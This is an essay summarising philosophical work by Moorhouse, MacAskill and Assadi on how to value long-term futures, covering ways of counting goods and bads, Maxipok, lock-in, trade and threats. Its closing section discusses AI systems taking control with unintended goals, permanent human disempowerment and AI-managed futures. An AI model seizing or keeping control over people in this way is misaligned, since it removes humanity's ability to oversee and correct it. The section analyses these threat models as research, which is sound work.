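Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of goods and 1 of bads to a second future with 5 units of goods and no bads. Let v(x) = x/(x + 1) for positive amounts, and v(−x) = −v(x). Separate counting applies v to goods and bads individually and adds the results, so the first future scores 10/11 − 1/2 ≈ 0.41 and is worse than the second, which scores 5/6 ≈ 0.83. Joint counting applies v to goods minus bads, so the first future scores 9/10 = 0.9 and is better than the second, which still scores 0.83.

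### Separate counting and tiny amounts of bad

If one unit is the amount of good in common-sense utopia, then common-sense utopia scores 0.5 on the same curve, halfway to the ceiling. Suppose people settle all 10²² star systems and make every one a paradise except a single system, which is as bad as each of the others is good. The goods score almost exactly 1 and the bads score −0.5, so the total is 0.5. A second bad system would lower the total to 0.33. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that on separate counting, using even one part in 10²² of humanity's resources for bads can prevent a mostly-great future. The same share of today's global wealth, which they put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

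Their example assumes that goods and bads have equal weight. If the worst futures are much worse than the best are good, an even smaller amount of bads is enough. MacAskill and Assadi think there is no limit to how bad things can get. They imagine a hell that fills the solar system, and a technology that will either end it painlessly before it starts or make it ten times larger. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of the painless end is above 90%. That threshold seems at least fairly plausible, as does the claim that one could always make a hell twice as bad by making it much bigger.

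A floor on badness has worse consequences. With separate counting, adding any amount of suffering to a world already near the floor makes almost no difference, so a small amount of happiness could justify adding it. With joint counting, someone in a terrible world should accept a gamble with an even chance of enormously more suffering and an even chance of enough happiness to cancel out the existing suffering.

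When goods and bads are counted separately, how narrow the target is depends on how far a civilisation expands. Suppose one part in 10,000 of whatever humanity builds turns out bad. A civilisation that settles all 10²² systems scores about 0, because both the goods and the bads are near their limits. One that stops at 100 systems scores 0.98, with 0.99 from the goods and −0.01 from the bads. So near-best futures are rare on this view only if civilisations usually expand until even a tiny share of bads becomes a large amount. Moorhouse and MacAskill think widespread settlement is likely if humanity survives, but on this view staying small would be an easy way to reach a near-best future.

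Counting goods and bads separately also requires a unit. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum summary of the essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse (posting as finm, 2025), finds this approach implausible because it isn't clear whether to count moments, whole lives or galaxies. An otherwise wonderful life with an occasional headache contains no bads if we count lives and several if we count moments. In a civilisation of 10²² star systems, counting those headaches could make the difference between a near-best future and a nearly worthless one.

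### Joint counting and scale-tipping

If goods and bads are counted jointly, the headaches hardly matter. If a galaxy-spanning civilisation devoted 40% of its resources to bads and 60% to equally weighty goods, the goods would still exceed the bads by far more than they do in a common-sense utopia, so the future's value would be close to the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that such views are easygoing, but think they have serious problems beyond those of judging only the difference humanity makes.

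The problem called scale-tipping arises when goods and bads nearly balance. Suppose a million galaxies of bads exactly cancel a million galaxies of goods, so the future is worth no more than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then make it a mostly-great future. It seems wrong that such a proportionally small change could achieve most of what is possible.

The same commenter proposed a view without this problem. It multiplies average well-being by a function of the number of people that rises more and more slowly. One more happy star system would barely change either figure, so it couldn't tip the balance. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the simplest version of this view, and agreed that it avoids scale-tipping. He objected that we would still have to use it to judge only the difference humanity makes, that it still makes the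 value of what we do depend on people elsewhere, and that it probably makes near-term extinction look very good. The commenter conceded that these were important weaknesses.

The objection about extinction applies to any view with a low ceiling and no floor. If common-sense utopia is close to the ceiling, the best future is only slightly better than one good star system. The worst future, with all 10²² systems optimised for suffering, could be 10²² times as bad as that one system is good. MacAskill and Assadi calculate that even a 1 in 10²² chance of that future would then make the expected value of survival negative. Extinction would be an improvement, and Greaves's test for an existential catastrophe would no longer work. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a possible reply, which is that if humanity didn't settle the region, aliens might, with an even greater risk of a terrible outcome.

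This can't be a reason to prefer separate to joint counting, since separate counting without a floor has the same consequence. It does count against low ceilings in general. But linear views also imply something most people can't accept, that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future is better than a guaranteed utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe the easygoing views as a narrow slice of the plausible ones, and this may be true of their classification without telling us much about how likely those views are to be correct. A person could reasonably give the easygoing views more credence than all the others together if they are more certain that common-sense utopia is nearly as good as possible than they are of any argument against it.

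### Combining views we are unsure about

Most people who think about these arguments will end up unsure which view is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three utilitarian views, each with a credence of one third. The first has no upper or lower limit on value, the second has both a ceiling and a floor, and the third has a ceiling but no floor and counts goods and bads jointly. On all three, extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1. Common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the first view and 0.8 on the other two. The worst feasible future scores −1 on the first two views and −10,000 on the third.

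The obvious way to combine the views is to average their scores. Common-sense utopia then gets (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 0.533, so it is a mostly-great future. Moorhouse and MacAskill express this as a gamble with a 54% chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise, although 0.533 rounds to 53%.

This average treats the distance between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on all three views, but nothing in the views themselves supports that assumption. Setting all three distances to 1 is a matter of convenience, like choosing Celsius or Fahrenheit, and doesn't determine how a gain on one view compares with a gain on another.

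Moorhouse and MacAskill object to always scoring the best feasible future at 1, using an example from astronomy. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the unlimited view, this made the best feasible future over a billion times better. If that future must still score 1, the score of anything with a fixed value, such as saving a particular city, falls to less than a billionth of what it was. The unlimited view would then lose almost all its influence over ordinary decisions because the universe turned out to be bigger, which seems absurd.

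Their alternative is to compare the views in pairs. The unlimited view and the view with no floor treat suffering the same way, so it is natural to give the worst future the same value on both. The view with no floor and the view with limits on both sides treat positive futures the same way, so it is natural to give the best future the same value on both. Together, these comparisons imply that if the best feasible future is worth 1 on the two views with a ceiling, it is worth 10,000 on the unlimited view. Common-sense utopia is then worth 1 on the unlimited view and 0.8 on the others, so all three give it similar values.

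On this scale, the best feasible future has an average value of 3,334 and common-sense utopia has an average value of 0.87. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.00026 of the best feasible future, compared with 0.533 under the obvious method. Both calculations use the same views and credences, so the difference comes entirely from how we compare the theories.

It also changes which plans look best. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options:

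- **Safety-focused:** a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction.
- **Upside-focused:** a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

The paper reports the rankings, but the numbers are only in a spreadsheet. The table shows the results of applying each method to the three views above, with eutopia scored as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst. Each row has its own units, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

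| What the three views agree on | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from extinction to the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| Distance from the worst future to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Distance from the worst future to the best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 167 | 1,667 |
| Typical spread of values, with the four futures equally likely | 0.35 | 0.46 |

The upside-focused option is far worse than extinction under the obvious method, because its 10% chance of dystopia scores −1,000 on the view with no floor. Under pairwise comparisons, the same option is ten times as good as the safe one, because the unlimited view matters so much more.

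The last row is a version of variance normalisation, which scales the views so that the values of possible futures have the same spread on each. It gives no view higher stakes overall, and Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more plausible than fixing the distance between two extreme outcomes. In their calculation, the safe option comes out slightly ahead. Assuming that all four futures are equally likely reverses the order, so the result depends on the probabilities we assign to the futures as well as on the views.

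Moorhouse and MacAskill claim that under both variance normalisation and pairwise comparison, the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the unlimited view than on the bounded ones, though they don't claim to know which method is right. So when every option is better than extinction, the unlimited view has the most influence, and a person who is unsure which view is right should act as if the target were narrow.

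In the discussion under MacAskill and finm's post, MacAskill used this point in reply to Shulman, who had argued that far more is at stake in worlds where success comes easily. MacAskill accepted this for worlds where people reliably work out what is best and do it. But he denied it for worlds where success is easy only because the correct moral view allows for little value, since reaching 100% of the possible value then means much less.

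There are two serious objections to giving the unlimited view more influence. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that if we imagine not knowing what the world is like, followers of the unlimited view would give up influence in our world to have most of it in worlds where people can create far more value, perhaps infinite value. MacAskill and Assadi raise the second objection when they consider similar methods for deciding how much better the best uses of resources are than the rest. Suppose you think the ratio is probably 10 but might be 1,000. If the larger ratio also means larger stakes, it can dominate the average. But then a ratio of 100,000 should dominate that one, unless you are a hundred times less confident in it, and a ratio of ten billion should dominate again. The expected value has no limit, which suggests that these methods give too much weight to whichever view allows for the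 most value. Pairwise comparison may have the same problem, since the unlimited view dominates there by allowing for so much more good.

### Futures that can't be compared

All of this assumes that any two futures are comparable. Moorhouse and MacAskill call it "a very substantive assumption" and say that further work should investigate how often it fails.

Suppose someone thinks that common-sense utopia is better than a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise, but worse than the same gamble with a 70% chance. For any chance in between, they think neither option is better, but they also don't think the two are equally good, since a slightly higher chance of the best future wouldn't necessarily make them prefer the gamble. They might think this because the best feasible future contains strange minds with strange goods, and they see no common scale for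 comparing those goods with a happy human life on Earth.

Common-sense utopia then has no single score, only a range from 0.3 to 0.7, which leaves open whether it is a mostly-great future. If many futures are like this, the view is neither fussy nor easygoing, because the number of futures that reach 0.5 is indefinite. Some incomplete views still allow numerical measurement, as Moorhouse and MacAskill note from work by the philosopher Erik Carlson, so a view can be usable without comparing everything. But a person who finds the best feasible future incomparable with most ordinary good ones has no reason to think that those futures either miss or achieve most of the value available.

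## Do possible futures fall into good ones and worthless ones?

A yes-or-no label such as "existential catastrophe" gives us most of the information we need if nearly every possible future is either close to worthless or close to the best. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (worthless) to 1 (the best), catastrophes leave futures worth at most 0.02 and all other futures are worth at least 0.9. If we learn that we have avoided catastrophe, we know the future's value to within 0.1. But if futures are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and we call those below 0.1 catastrophes, we learn only that the future is worth at least 0.1.

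In a passage that *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes, Bostrom wrote that the usefulness of the concept of existential catastrophe depends on whether the likely futures "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", the very good and the very bad. He thought it would be less useful if many roughly equally plausible scenarios varied continuously in how good they are.

Bostrom also proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which depends on the same condition. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, objected that Bostrom's case for this priority shows only that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important. Many other actions could affect that potential, and the case gives no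 reason to favour reducing existential risk over them.

MacAskill and Assadi think that Maxipok needs an assumption they call Dichotomy. According to Dichotomy, the difference that intelligent life originating with humans makes to the value of the universe has a significant chance of being near zero or low, a significant chance of being high, and very little chance of being in between. It also implies that no action can move the future outside these two clusters. If differences within each cluster are small compared with the gap between the clusters, and we can change the probability of ending up in the low-value one, then that probability is nearly all that matters.

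### Existential and trajectory impact

To compare Maxipok with the alternatives, MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action x into two parts. They measure it against a baseline b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money:

change in expected value = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

where:

- P_x and P_b are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe with the action and with the baseline;
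- K_x and K_b are the expected values of the future in each case if we do avoid it.

The first term is the action's existential impact, and the second is its trajectory impact. The formula counts a catastrophe as worth zero.

Their main example is a case called *Strong World Government*. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth. The world's governments could form a strong world government, which would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If a surviving future without the world government is worth 1, the change in expected value is

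(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

Forming the government therefore lowers the future's expected value by about 4%, but Maxipok recommends it because it makes an OK outcome certain. A permanent loss of 5% is much too small to be an existential catastrophe, so the rule doesn't count it.

The result depends on the figures. The government would be worth forming if it removed a risk of more than 5%. It could also be worth forming if the 1% risk would otherwise return every century. After six centuries, the chance of survival without the government would be 0.99⁶, or about 94%, and a 6% chance of losing the future is worse in expectation than losing 5% of its value.

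The split is slightly arbitrary when an action changes both factors a lot. Suppose an action raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 50% to 100%, and the value of a surviving future from 0.2 to 0.8. The formula gives an existential impact of 0.1 and a trajectory impact of 0.6. If we valued the extra chance of survival at 0.8 instead of 0.2, the figures would be 0.4 and 0.3. The total gain is 0.7 either way, so the choice of value affects how we describe the action but not whether it is worth taking.

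Dichotomy implies that no lasting change could reduce the value of the future by only 5%, so anyone who accepts it has to say that cases like *Strong World Government* hardly ever arise. This might be because value has a ceiling, or because the best uses of resources are so good that everything else is worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi reject the first explanation and are agnostic about the second. Bostrom's own explanation is that many good enough civilisations would approach the best possible track over time.

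### Would good-enough civilisations find the best track?

MacAskill and Assadi interpret Bostrom's suggestion to mean that any civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%. They compare this to a planet's gravity. An object that comes close enough goes into orbit or hits the planet, and any other object escapes, so none stays suspended in between. Futures would still fall into two clusters even if cultural evolution pushed every surviving civilisation towards the same mediocre society, with that society as one cluster and extinction as the other.

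Their main reply is to imagine an immortal dictator with permanent control of the world. Evolutionary pressures wouldn't constrain someone with no competitors, so society would depend on what the dictator wanted. The dictator might learn what is good and not care. Even if learning what is good would make anyone care about it, a dictator who liked their current goals could avoid learning it, or commit the world's resources to those goals beforehand.

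This is a good reply to the claim that civilisations inevitably improve, but it doesn't by itself refute Dichotomy. A dictator who ignored the good completely might produce a future worth almost nothing, which would belong in the bad cluster. A future in between would require a ruler who does some good and then stops, or several rulers with different aims.

The dictator is also an extreme case, and most people with power might do better. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether most of them would come to understand what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely even under reasonably good conditions. But a surprising number of people who read their drafts expected it, and even thought a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly-great future.

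People with very different moral views already agree on a lot, which is a reason for optimism, but the agreement may not last. Nearly everyone values health, wealth and freedom because these are useful for almost any purpose, and people may disagree once they have plenty of them and have to decide what to use them for. People also have strong incentives to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, after its president reported a divine revelation. And people haven't yet reflected on morality for very long, so their views may diverge as they reflect more. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people who start together and each walk 10 metres. They will still be close, whatever directions they choose, but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

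Past moral progress is also weak evidence that values will keep improving. We judge that progress by modern values, so history naturally seems to have moved towards them. Even if the progress is real, its causes may not continue. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by protesting and organising, but chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do that, and companies could design digital minds that never complain.

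Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and errors of reasoning, and would probably be better at ethics than any human, but people would still have to want that kind of advice. Politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their worldview and ask them how to act on it, not whether it is wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill also give the example of someone buying their partner a birthday present. Most people would still buy it even if they suspected that, after countless years of reflection, they could no longer justify giving their partner's interests special importance.

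They also argue more generally that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, most people may find them alien, and may ignore them or avoid learning them. If there aren't, people who reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two classical utilitarians would converge only if they agreed on exactly which experiences are best, out of a vast range that no human has had.

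The second half of this argument is less convincing for people who share many of their starting points and want to agree. Some readers told Moorhouse and MacAskill that, after reflecting, they expected to still want other people to get what those people want, which would bring their aims closer together. Moorhouse and MacAskill replied that everyone involved may have changed so much by then that this expectation is like a six-year-old's confidence that they and a classmate will be best friends forever. Their reply is a reason to doubt that people's aims would move closer together, but hardly a reason to rule it out.

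### Running out of selfish uses for wealth

People might do enormous good without becoming any more moral, simply because they run out of other things to spend money on. MacAskill and Assadi describe this argument with a utility function of the form

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is what a person spends on themselves and y is what they spend on moral aims. Each extra unit of x adds less than the one before, but each extra unit of y adds about the same amount. Suppose f(x) is 100 × ln(x), and g(y) is only 0.001 × y, so the person cares very little about doing good. The last unit they spend on themselves adds 100/x, which falls below 0.001 once x passes 100,000. With 50,000 units they give nothing away, but with a billion they spend 99.99% of it on moral aims.

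If advanced technology makes people billions of times richer, almost everyone with even a slight preference for doing good would devote nearly all their resources to it. The value of the future would depend mainly on whether people survived to become that rich, as Maxipok implies.

However, this argument shows only that most resources will go to whichever preferences are slowest to be satisfied as resources grow, and these may be selfish. Someone might want to live as long as possible, make ever more blissful copies of themselves, or collect galaxies. If only one person wants to be the richest person alive, that desire can be fully satisfied, but if many people want it, their combined demand for wealth has no limit. Moral aims can also be mistaken. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of people who build endless temples to their favoured god.

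The evidence from today's rich is mixed. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. But billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that giving may be 20–50% of what billionaires spend. Saved money can also go to charity later. So the figures are compatible with a fairly strong shift towards giving, although they don't measure whether the money does any good.

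Patience could also help altruists. People who care about later generations may save more, so they could come to own most of the world's wealth. But saving works equally well for patient people with selfish or mistaken aims, and the most important decisions may come before savings have had time to grow.

### Partial agreement and trade

A mostly-great future might not require most people to want the right things, because a minority who did could trade with everyone else. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, calls this the most likely way to get close to eutopia. The minority could be as small as one person in a million, or about 8,000 people today.

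Trade works well when groups want different things. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, and a small group of total utilitarians wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with happy lives. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the utilitarians get every other galaxy within reach, both groups get nearly everything they want. Groups could also trade because some prefer nearby resources, want benefits sooner or are less willing to take risks. Sometimes they could use the same resources. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings with plenty of both.

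Advanced AI could make such bargains easier by finding them, negotiating them and enforcing the contracts. For example, most people might care very little about how digital minds are treated, but a minority who cared a lot could pay for them to be treated well if that were cheap.

Trade works badly between groups that both want as many resources as possible for different purposes. For example, two groups that want to build temples to different gods can do little for each other. If the correct moral view is linear in resources, its followers could therefore depend mainly on the share of resources they have before trading begins. As a rough guess about this share, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that altruists will be about ten times as common among people whose preferences are roughly linear in resources as in the whole population. If 1 in 1,000 people are altruistic, they will be about 1%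 of that group.

On this guess, trade alone is unlikely to produce a mostly-great future if the correct view is linear. Suppose that people with linear preferences end up with nearly all the resources and share them equally, and that nobody else's use of them is worth much. Altruists who follow the correct view would then have to be 5% of the population to control half the resources. If they were only 1%, the future would still be worth about 0.1, which is neither worthless nor mostly great.

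### How threats could undo the gains

Groups that can bargain can also threaten each other. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her resources. If he refuses and she does it, the world is worse in his view than if she had never existed. If he gives in, he loses resources he would have used well. People with good values may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody carries out a threat.

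Even a few executed threats could do serious damage. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a future in which executed threats take up 1% of all resources. If a unit of resources can do as much harm as good, the future loses at most two percentage points of its value, since 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If a unit can do 100 times as much harm as good, the total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction.

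The table shows whether they think partial agreement and trade would lead to a mostly-great future. "Joint" and "separate" are the two ways of counting goods and bads on a bounded view.

| Correct moral view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, joint, bads don't weigh much more than goods | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded, joint, bads weigh much more | Unlikely | Likely |
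| Bounded, separate | Unlikely, with a total of zero at most | Likely |
| Linear, bads don't weigh much more | Uncertain, and unlikely if groups can't share resources well | Unlikely in most cases |
| Linear, bads weigh much more | Unlikely | Unlikely in most cases |

Preventing threats matters most on the bounded views, where it can turn a failure into a mostly-great future, but it may be hard to do. Laws against blackmail already exist, but no legal system prohibits every threat that would make the world worse, and Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure all groups would accept one that did. They also say they haven't looked into threats in much depth, so the table is a sketch of the argument rather than a forecast.

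Trade also fails if only a few people hold power, because the correct view may have no followers among them. A majority could also ban the things a minority values most.

MacAskill has estimated the future's expected value if humanity survives, although he and Moorhouse don't give a probability for a mostly-great future. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, he put this value below 1% of what it could be. He moved closer to 10% after seeing some of the arguments about convergence and trade, and settled on 5–10% after studying them further. In Forethought's summary, he says the prospect of trade is enough to put the figure comfortably above 1%, at least if we set aside the risk of futures with enormous amounts of suffering.

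We can't infer from these estimates whether Dichotomy is true. An expected value of 0.07 could come from a 7% chance of the best feasible future and a 93% chance of a worthless one, or from the certainty of a future worth 0.07. Maxipok would suit the first case far better than the second.

### Dividing resources

Intermediate futures are easy to imagine if several groups share the universe and don't trade much. MacAskill and Assadi think this counts against Dichotomy even if the best use of resources is vastly better than any other. Suppose the best use is worth 1 per unit of resources and ordinary uses are worth 0.001. If people who pursue the best use control a share s of all resources, the future is worth

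s × 1 + (1 − s) × 0.001,

or about s. With 5% of the resources they achieve about 0.05 of the possible value, and with 60% they achieve about 0.6. The same thing happens when each person spends part of their wealth well and part of it badly.

These shares could last, because attacking another star system may be so difficult that even a much weaker group could defend what it has. The defenders could surround themselves with clouds of dust, for example, or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If the shares do last, small changes in who has influence when people first settle space could permanently affect the value of the future, even though none of them is drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

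A forum commenter on the paper argued that dividing resources could support Dichotomy if there are enough groups. Suppose 10,000 groups each have an independent 10% chance of using their resources in the best way, and otherwise achieve nothing. Nearly every surviving civilisation then has a total value between 0.09 and 0.11, and the only other possibility is extinction. This restores two clusters, but Dichotomy also says that our actions can't move them. If better moral education raised each group's chance from 10% to 12%, the upper cluster would move up by a fifth without any change in the risk of extinction.

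MacAskill and Assadi also argue from uncertainty. Someone who gives 50% credence to two narrow clusters and 50% to an even spread of values between 0 and 1 should think there is a 40% chance that the future will be worth between 0.1 and 0.9, which is inconsistent with Dichotomy. They admit that this argument is too quick, because the theories that imply Dichotomy might also be the ones on which the most is at stake. Someone might think, for instance, that morality matters more if it is objective, and that people would discover an objective morality and follow it. The dictator who learns what is good and doesn't care is a counterexample to the second claim.

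Maxipok could also hold without Dichotomy if nothing short of an existential catastrophe had lasting effects. Perhaps the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in values all fade over millions of years. But if only extinction has lasting effects, the rule should be to maximise the chance that a civilisation originating with humans survives. That rule gives no reason to work on preventing an AI takeover, since the AI systems would continue such a civilisation even if they killed every human. MacAskill and Assadi also reject the premise, because they think a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

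### A weaker form of Dichotomy

Dichotomy is a very strong claim, and refuting it may not weaken Maxipok much. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts, Cotton-Barratt says he thinks Dichotomy was always implausible and doubts that Bostrom would have accepted it. He argues that Maxipok is a heuristic, so it can't be true or false and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might use. He thinks that showing that better options exist isn't enough to replace it, because we would also need practical guidance on finding them.

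He objects partly to how MacAskill and Assadi make Maxipok precise, because few rules of thumb could meet their standard. In their version, any action that is near-best overall in the most important decisions must also be near-best, or close to it, at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact must achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

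Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker claim much more plausible. He suggests that most lock-ins that have predictable long-term effects on the value of civilisation and move it away from the best outcomes would leave us with less than 10% of the value we would have without any such lock-in. Those lock-ins would therefore be existential catastrophes themselves. He accepts exceptions, such as dividing the universe equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

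Neither MacAskill nor Assadi appears to have answered this comment in the thread. In a separate discussion of the *Better Futures* essays, Moorhouse also treats Maxipok as a heuristic. He treats his own advice to aim for great futures the same way, and judges both by how well they approximate choosing the option with the highest expected value. So the remaining disagreement is mainly about how often the less severe lock-ins matter.

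The five-factor product model, in which an open future is worth 0.03 on average, gives a rough test of the weaker claim. Suppose a lock-in fixes one factor at a random value and leaves the others open. It reduces expected value if the factor is below 0.5, but it leaves less than 10% of the original expected value only if the factor is below 0.05, so only a tenth of harmful lock-ins are that bad.

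If lock-ins fix all five factors at random, 43% of the harmful ones leave less than 10% of the open future's expected value, which is still less than half of them. But people in an open future might gradually correct their mistakes. If that brought the average value to 0.3, 73% of the harmful lock-ins would leave less than 10% of it. The weaker claim is therefore most plausible for lock-ins that settle nearly everything at once, in a world that would otherwise have improved a lot.

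Even if most kinds of harmful lock-in are catastrophic, the milder kinds may account for more of the expected loss. Suppose there is a 9% chance of a lock-in that destroys 95% of the future's value, and a 30% chance of one that destroys 40%. The first contributes 0.09 × 0.95 = 0.086 to the expected loss, and the second contributes 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If only losses of at least 50% count as catastrophes, someone following Maxipok would ignore the second lock-in, and so more than half of the expected loss. If the second lock-in had only a 1% chance, they would ignore less than 5% of the expected loss.

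### When the label leaves too much out

If catastrophe is worth nothing, expected value is P × K, where P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K is the value of the future if we avoid it. Changing either factor by a given percentage therefore changes expected value by the same percentage. Maxipok is a good guide when the available choices change P by a much larger percentage than K, as is probably the case with preventing an engineered pandemic that might kill everyone. It is a bad guide when the percentages are similar and one factor rises while the other falls, as with the world government.

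The "OK" category can also be very broad. As in the earlier example, an event that fixes the future's value at 0.05 of the best feasible value isn't an existential catastrophe if we expected only 0.08. So one OK outcome can be worth 0.05 and another 1, twenty times as much, yet they count as equally good under Maxipok. A graded score is far more useful here, though it would add very little on a view where every surviving future is worth at least 0.9.

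However, a graded score is harder to use. A reader commenting on *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, complains that we don't even know how to reduce existential risk, since it isn't clear whether to slow AI development or to press ahead and try to make AI safe before less careful developers succeed. It is presumably even harder to work out which institutions would make the next million years 5% better.

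It is also harder to agree on. Another forum commenter pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might all agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent, or even on how to decide. Some of MacAskill and Assadi's proposals avoid part of this difficulty by postponing the decision. For example, governments could temporarily ban claims to resources in space, or require major treaties to come up for renewal. Rival countries could support such measures without agreeing on how good any particular future would be.

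## What is a safe future that humans no longer steer?

A ban on claims to resources in space postpones the decision about how to use them, but leaves it to humans. In an AI-managed future, AI systems make that decision, and humans can't take it back. Knowing that people in such a future are safe and well off isn't enough to tell how good it is, because two futures with identical cities on Earth could differ completely in how AI systems use the resources in space.

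Most of the uncertainty is about what the AI systems do with resources that people don't need. A rich and contented human population might occupy one star system out of the 10²² that humanity could reach. The AI systems could leave the rest alone, turn them into machinery that benefits nobody, or fill them with flourishing lives. Nearly all the value of the future depends on this choice if value increases linearly with resources, but perhaps very little of it does if value has a low upper bound.

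We also need to know why human self-rule matters, if it does. It might matter only because people who govern themselves can notice and correct their mistakes. In that case, losing it does no harm if the AI systems avoid serious mistakes or correct their own. Or self-rule might be good in itself, so that a civilisation humans don't direct lacks something however well it goes. If the value of self-rule adds to that of other goods, its loss could be small compared with the value of galaxies full of good lives. But if it multiplies their value, as the factors do in the product model, its loss could remove most of the value of everything else. This is mostly an ethical question, but people who answer it differently will give the same future different scores.

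Finally, the arrangement might not last. Humans by definition can't undo it, but the AI systems could hand the decision back to them, or the systems' values could change. How much this would help depends on what the systems have done by then. If they have left the galaxies empty, they could still use them well later, but a mediocre settlement of every galaxy may be very hard to reverse.

It helps to compare three versions of the AI-managed future. In the *reserve*, people live well on Earth and the rest of the universe is unused or wasted. In the *decent expansion*, the AI systems put other galaxies to good uses, but ones far from the best. For example, they might create enormous numbers of pleasant but shallow lives when much richer ones were possible. In the *excellent steward*, the AI systems pursue near-best uses, and humans lack only the power to decide. People on Earth might not be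 able to tell from their own lives which version they were in.

### Which version would AI systems choose?

The reserve seems the most likely of the three if AI systems take control with goals that people didn't intend. AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic*, an introductory article on AI risk, argues that such systems would carry out big and complicated projects, but that joy and consciousness probably wouldn't help with them, so it would be a coincidence if the systems ended up leading good lives. The article also treats this kind of takeover as inherently permanent. A pandemic strikes once and the survivors can rebuild, whereas an AI system that takes control for long-term purposes would keep shaping the world to suit those purposes.

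AI systems that control the future might still keep humans alive. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, compares the situation with humans discovering a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. We probably wouldn't let the octopuses die out or suffer if protecting them was safe and took very few resources. AI systems might feel the same way about us if they had learned from human writing, or if people had partly succeeded in giving them good values. If they could also prevent their own values from drifting, their protection could last indefinitely.

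A slight concern for humans might not be enough, though. An AI system willing to give a billionth of its resources to anything it cared about slightly could easily spare the solar system. But one that wanted the best arrangement of matter by its own standards would compare human life with whatever else it could build from the same matter, and wouldn't spare the solar system just because it is a tiny fraction of the universe.

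The octopus comparison also gives no reason to expect more than a reserve. We might protect the octopuses without devoting the rest of the universe to what they would have wanted. An excellent steward would have to care about what is good far beyond Earth and work out what that is. AISafety.info notes that moral reflection doesn't come automatically with competence, so people would have to build AI systems that engage in it or help with it.

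Whether expansion by AI systems is wasteful or decent depends partly on whether those systems have experiences and how well their lives go. If they have good lives, a galaxy used for purposes humans find meaningless could still contain a great deal of value. If neither they nor anyone they create can feel anything, the same galaxy is worth nothing on the view that only experience matters.

### What humans would lose

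The term "human disempowerment", often used for all these futures, covers several different losses. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, separates them by distinguishing two kinds of power. Power *over* someone is the ability to get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. Power *to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things. AI systems could gain a great deal of the second kind without taking any from humans, just as a researcher who cures cancer can become rich while also enabling patients to do more.

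Using this distinction, Bales identifies three forms of disempowerment:

- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over humans.
- **Incapacitation:** humans lose the power to build flourishing lives, including the power to get food and shelter, form relationships and find meaning.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity as a species loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

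An AI-managed future involves almost complete disenfranchisement but, since people live well, little or no incapacitation. It is harder to say whether it involves domination. A basketball coach has power over the players, deciding how they train and who plays where, but doesn't dominate them if they consent and the coach uses the power to develop their skills and careers. An excellent AI steward would also use its power to benefit people, but they couldn't withdraw their consent, as players presumably can by leaving a team, and most of them would have been born too late to give it.

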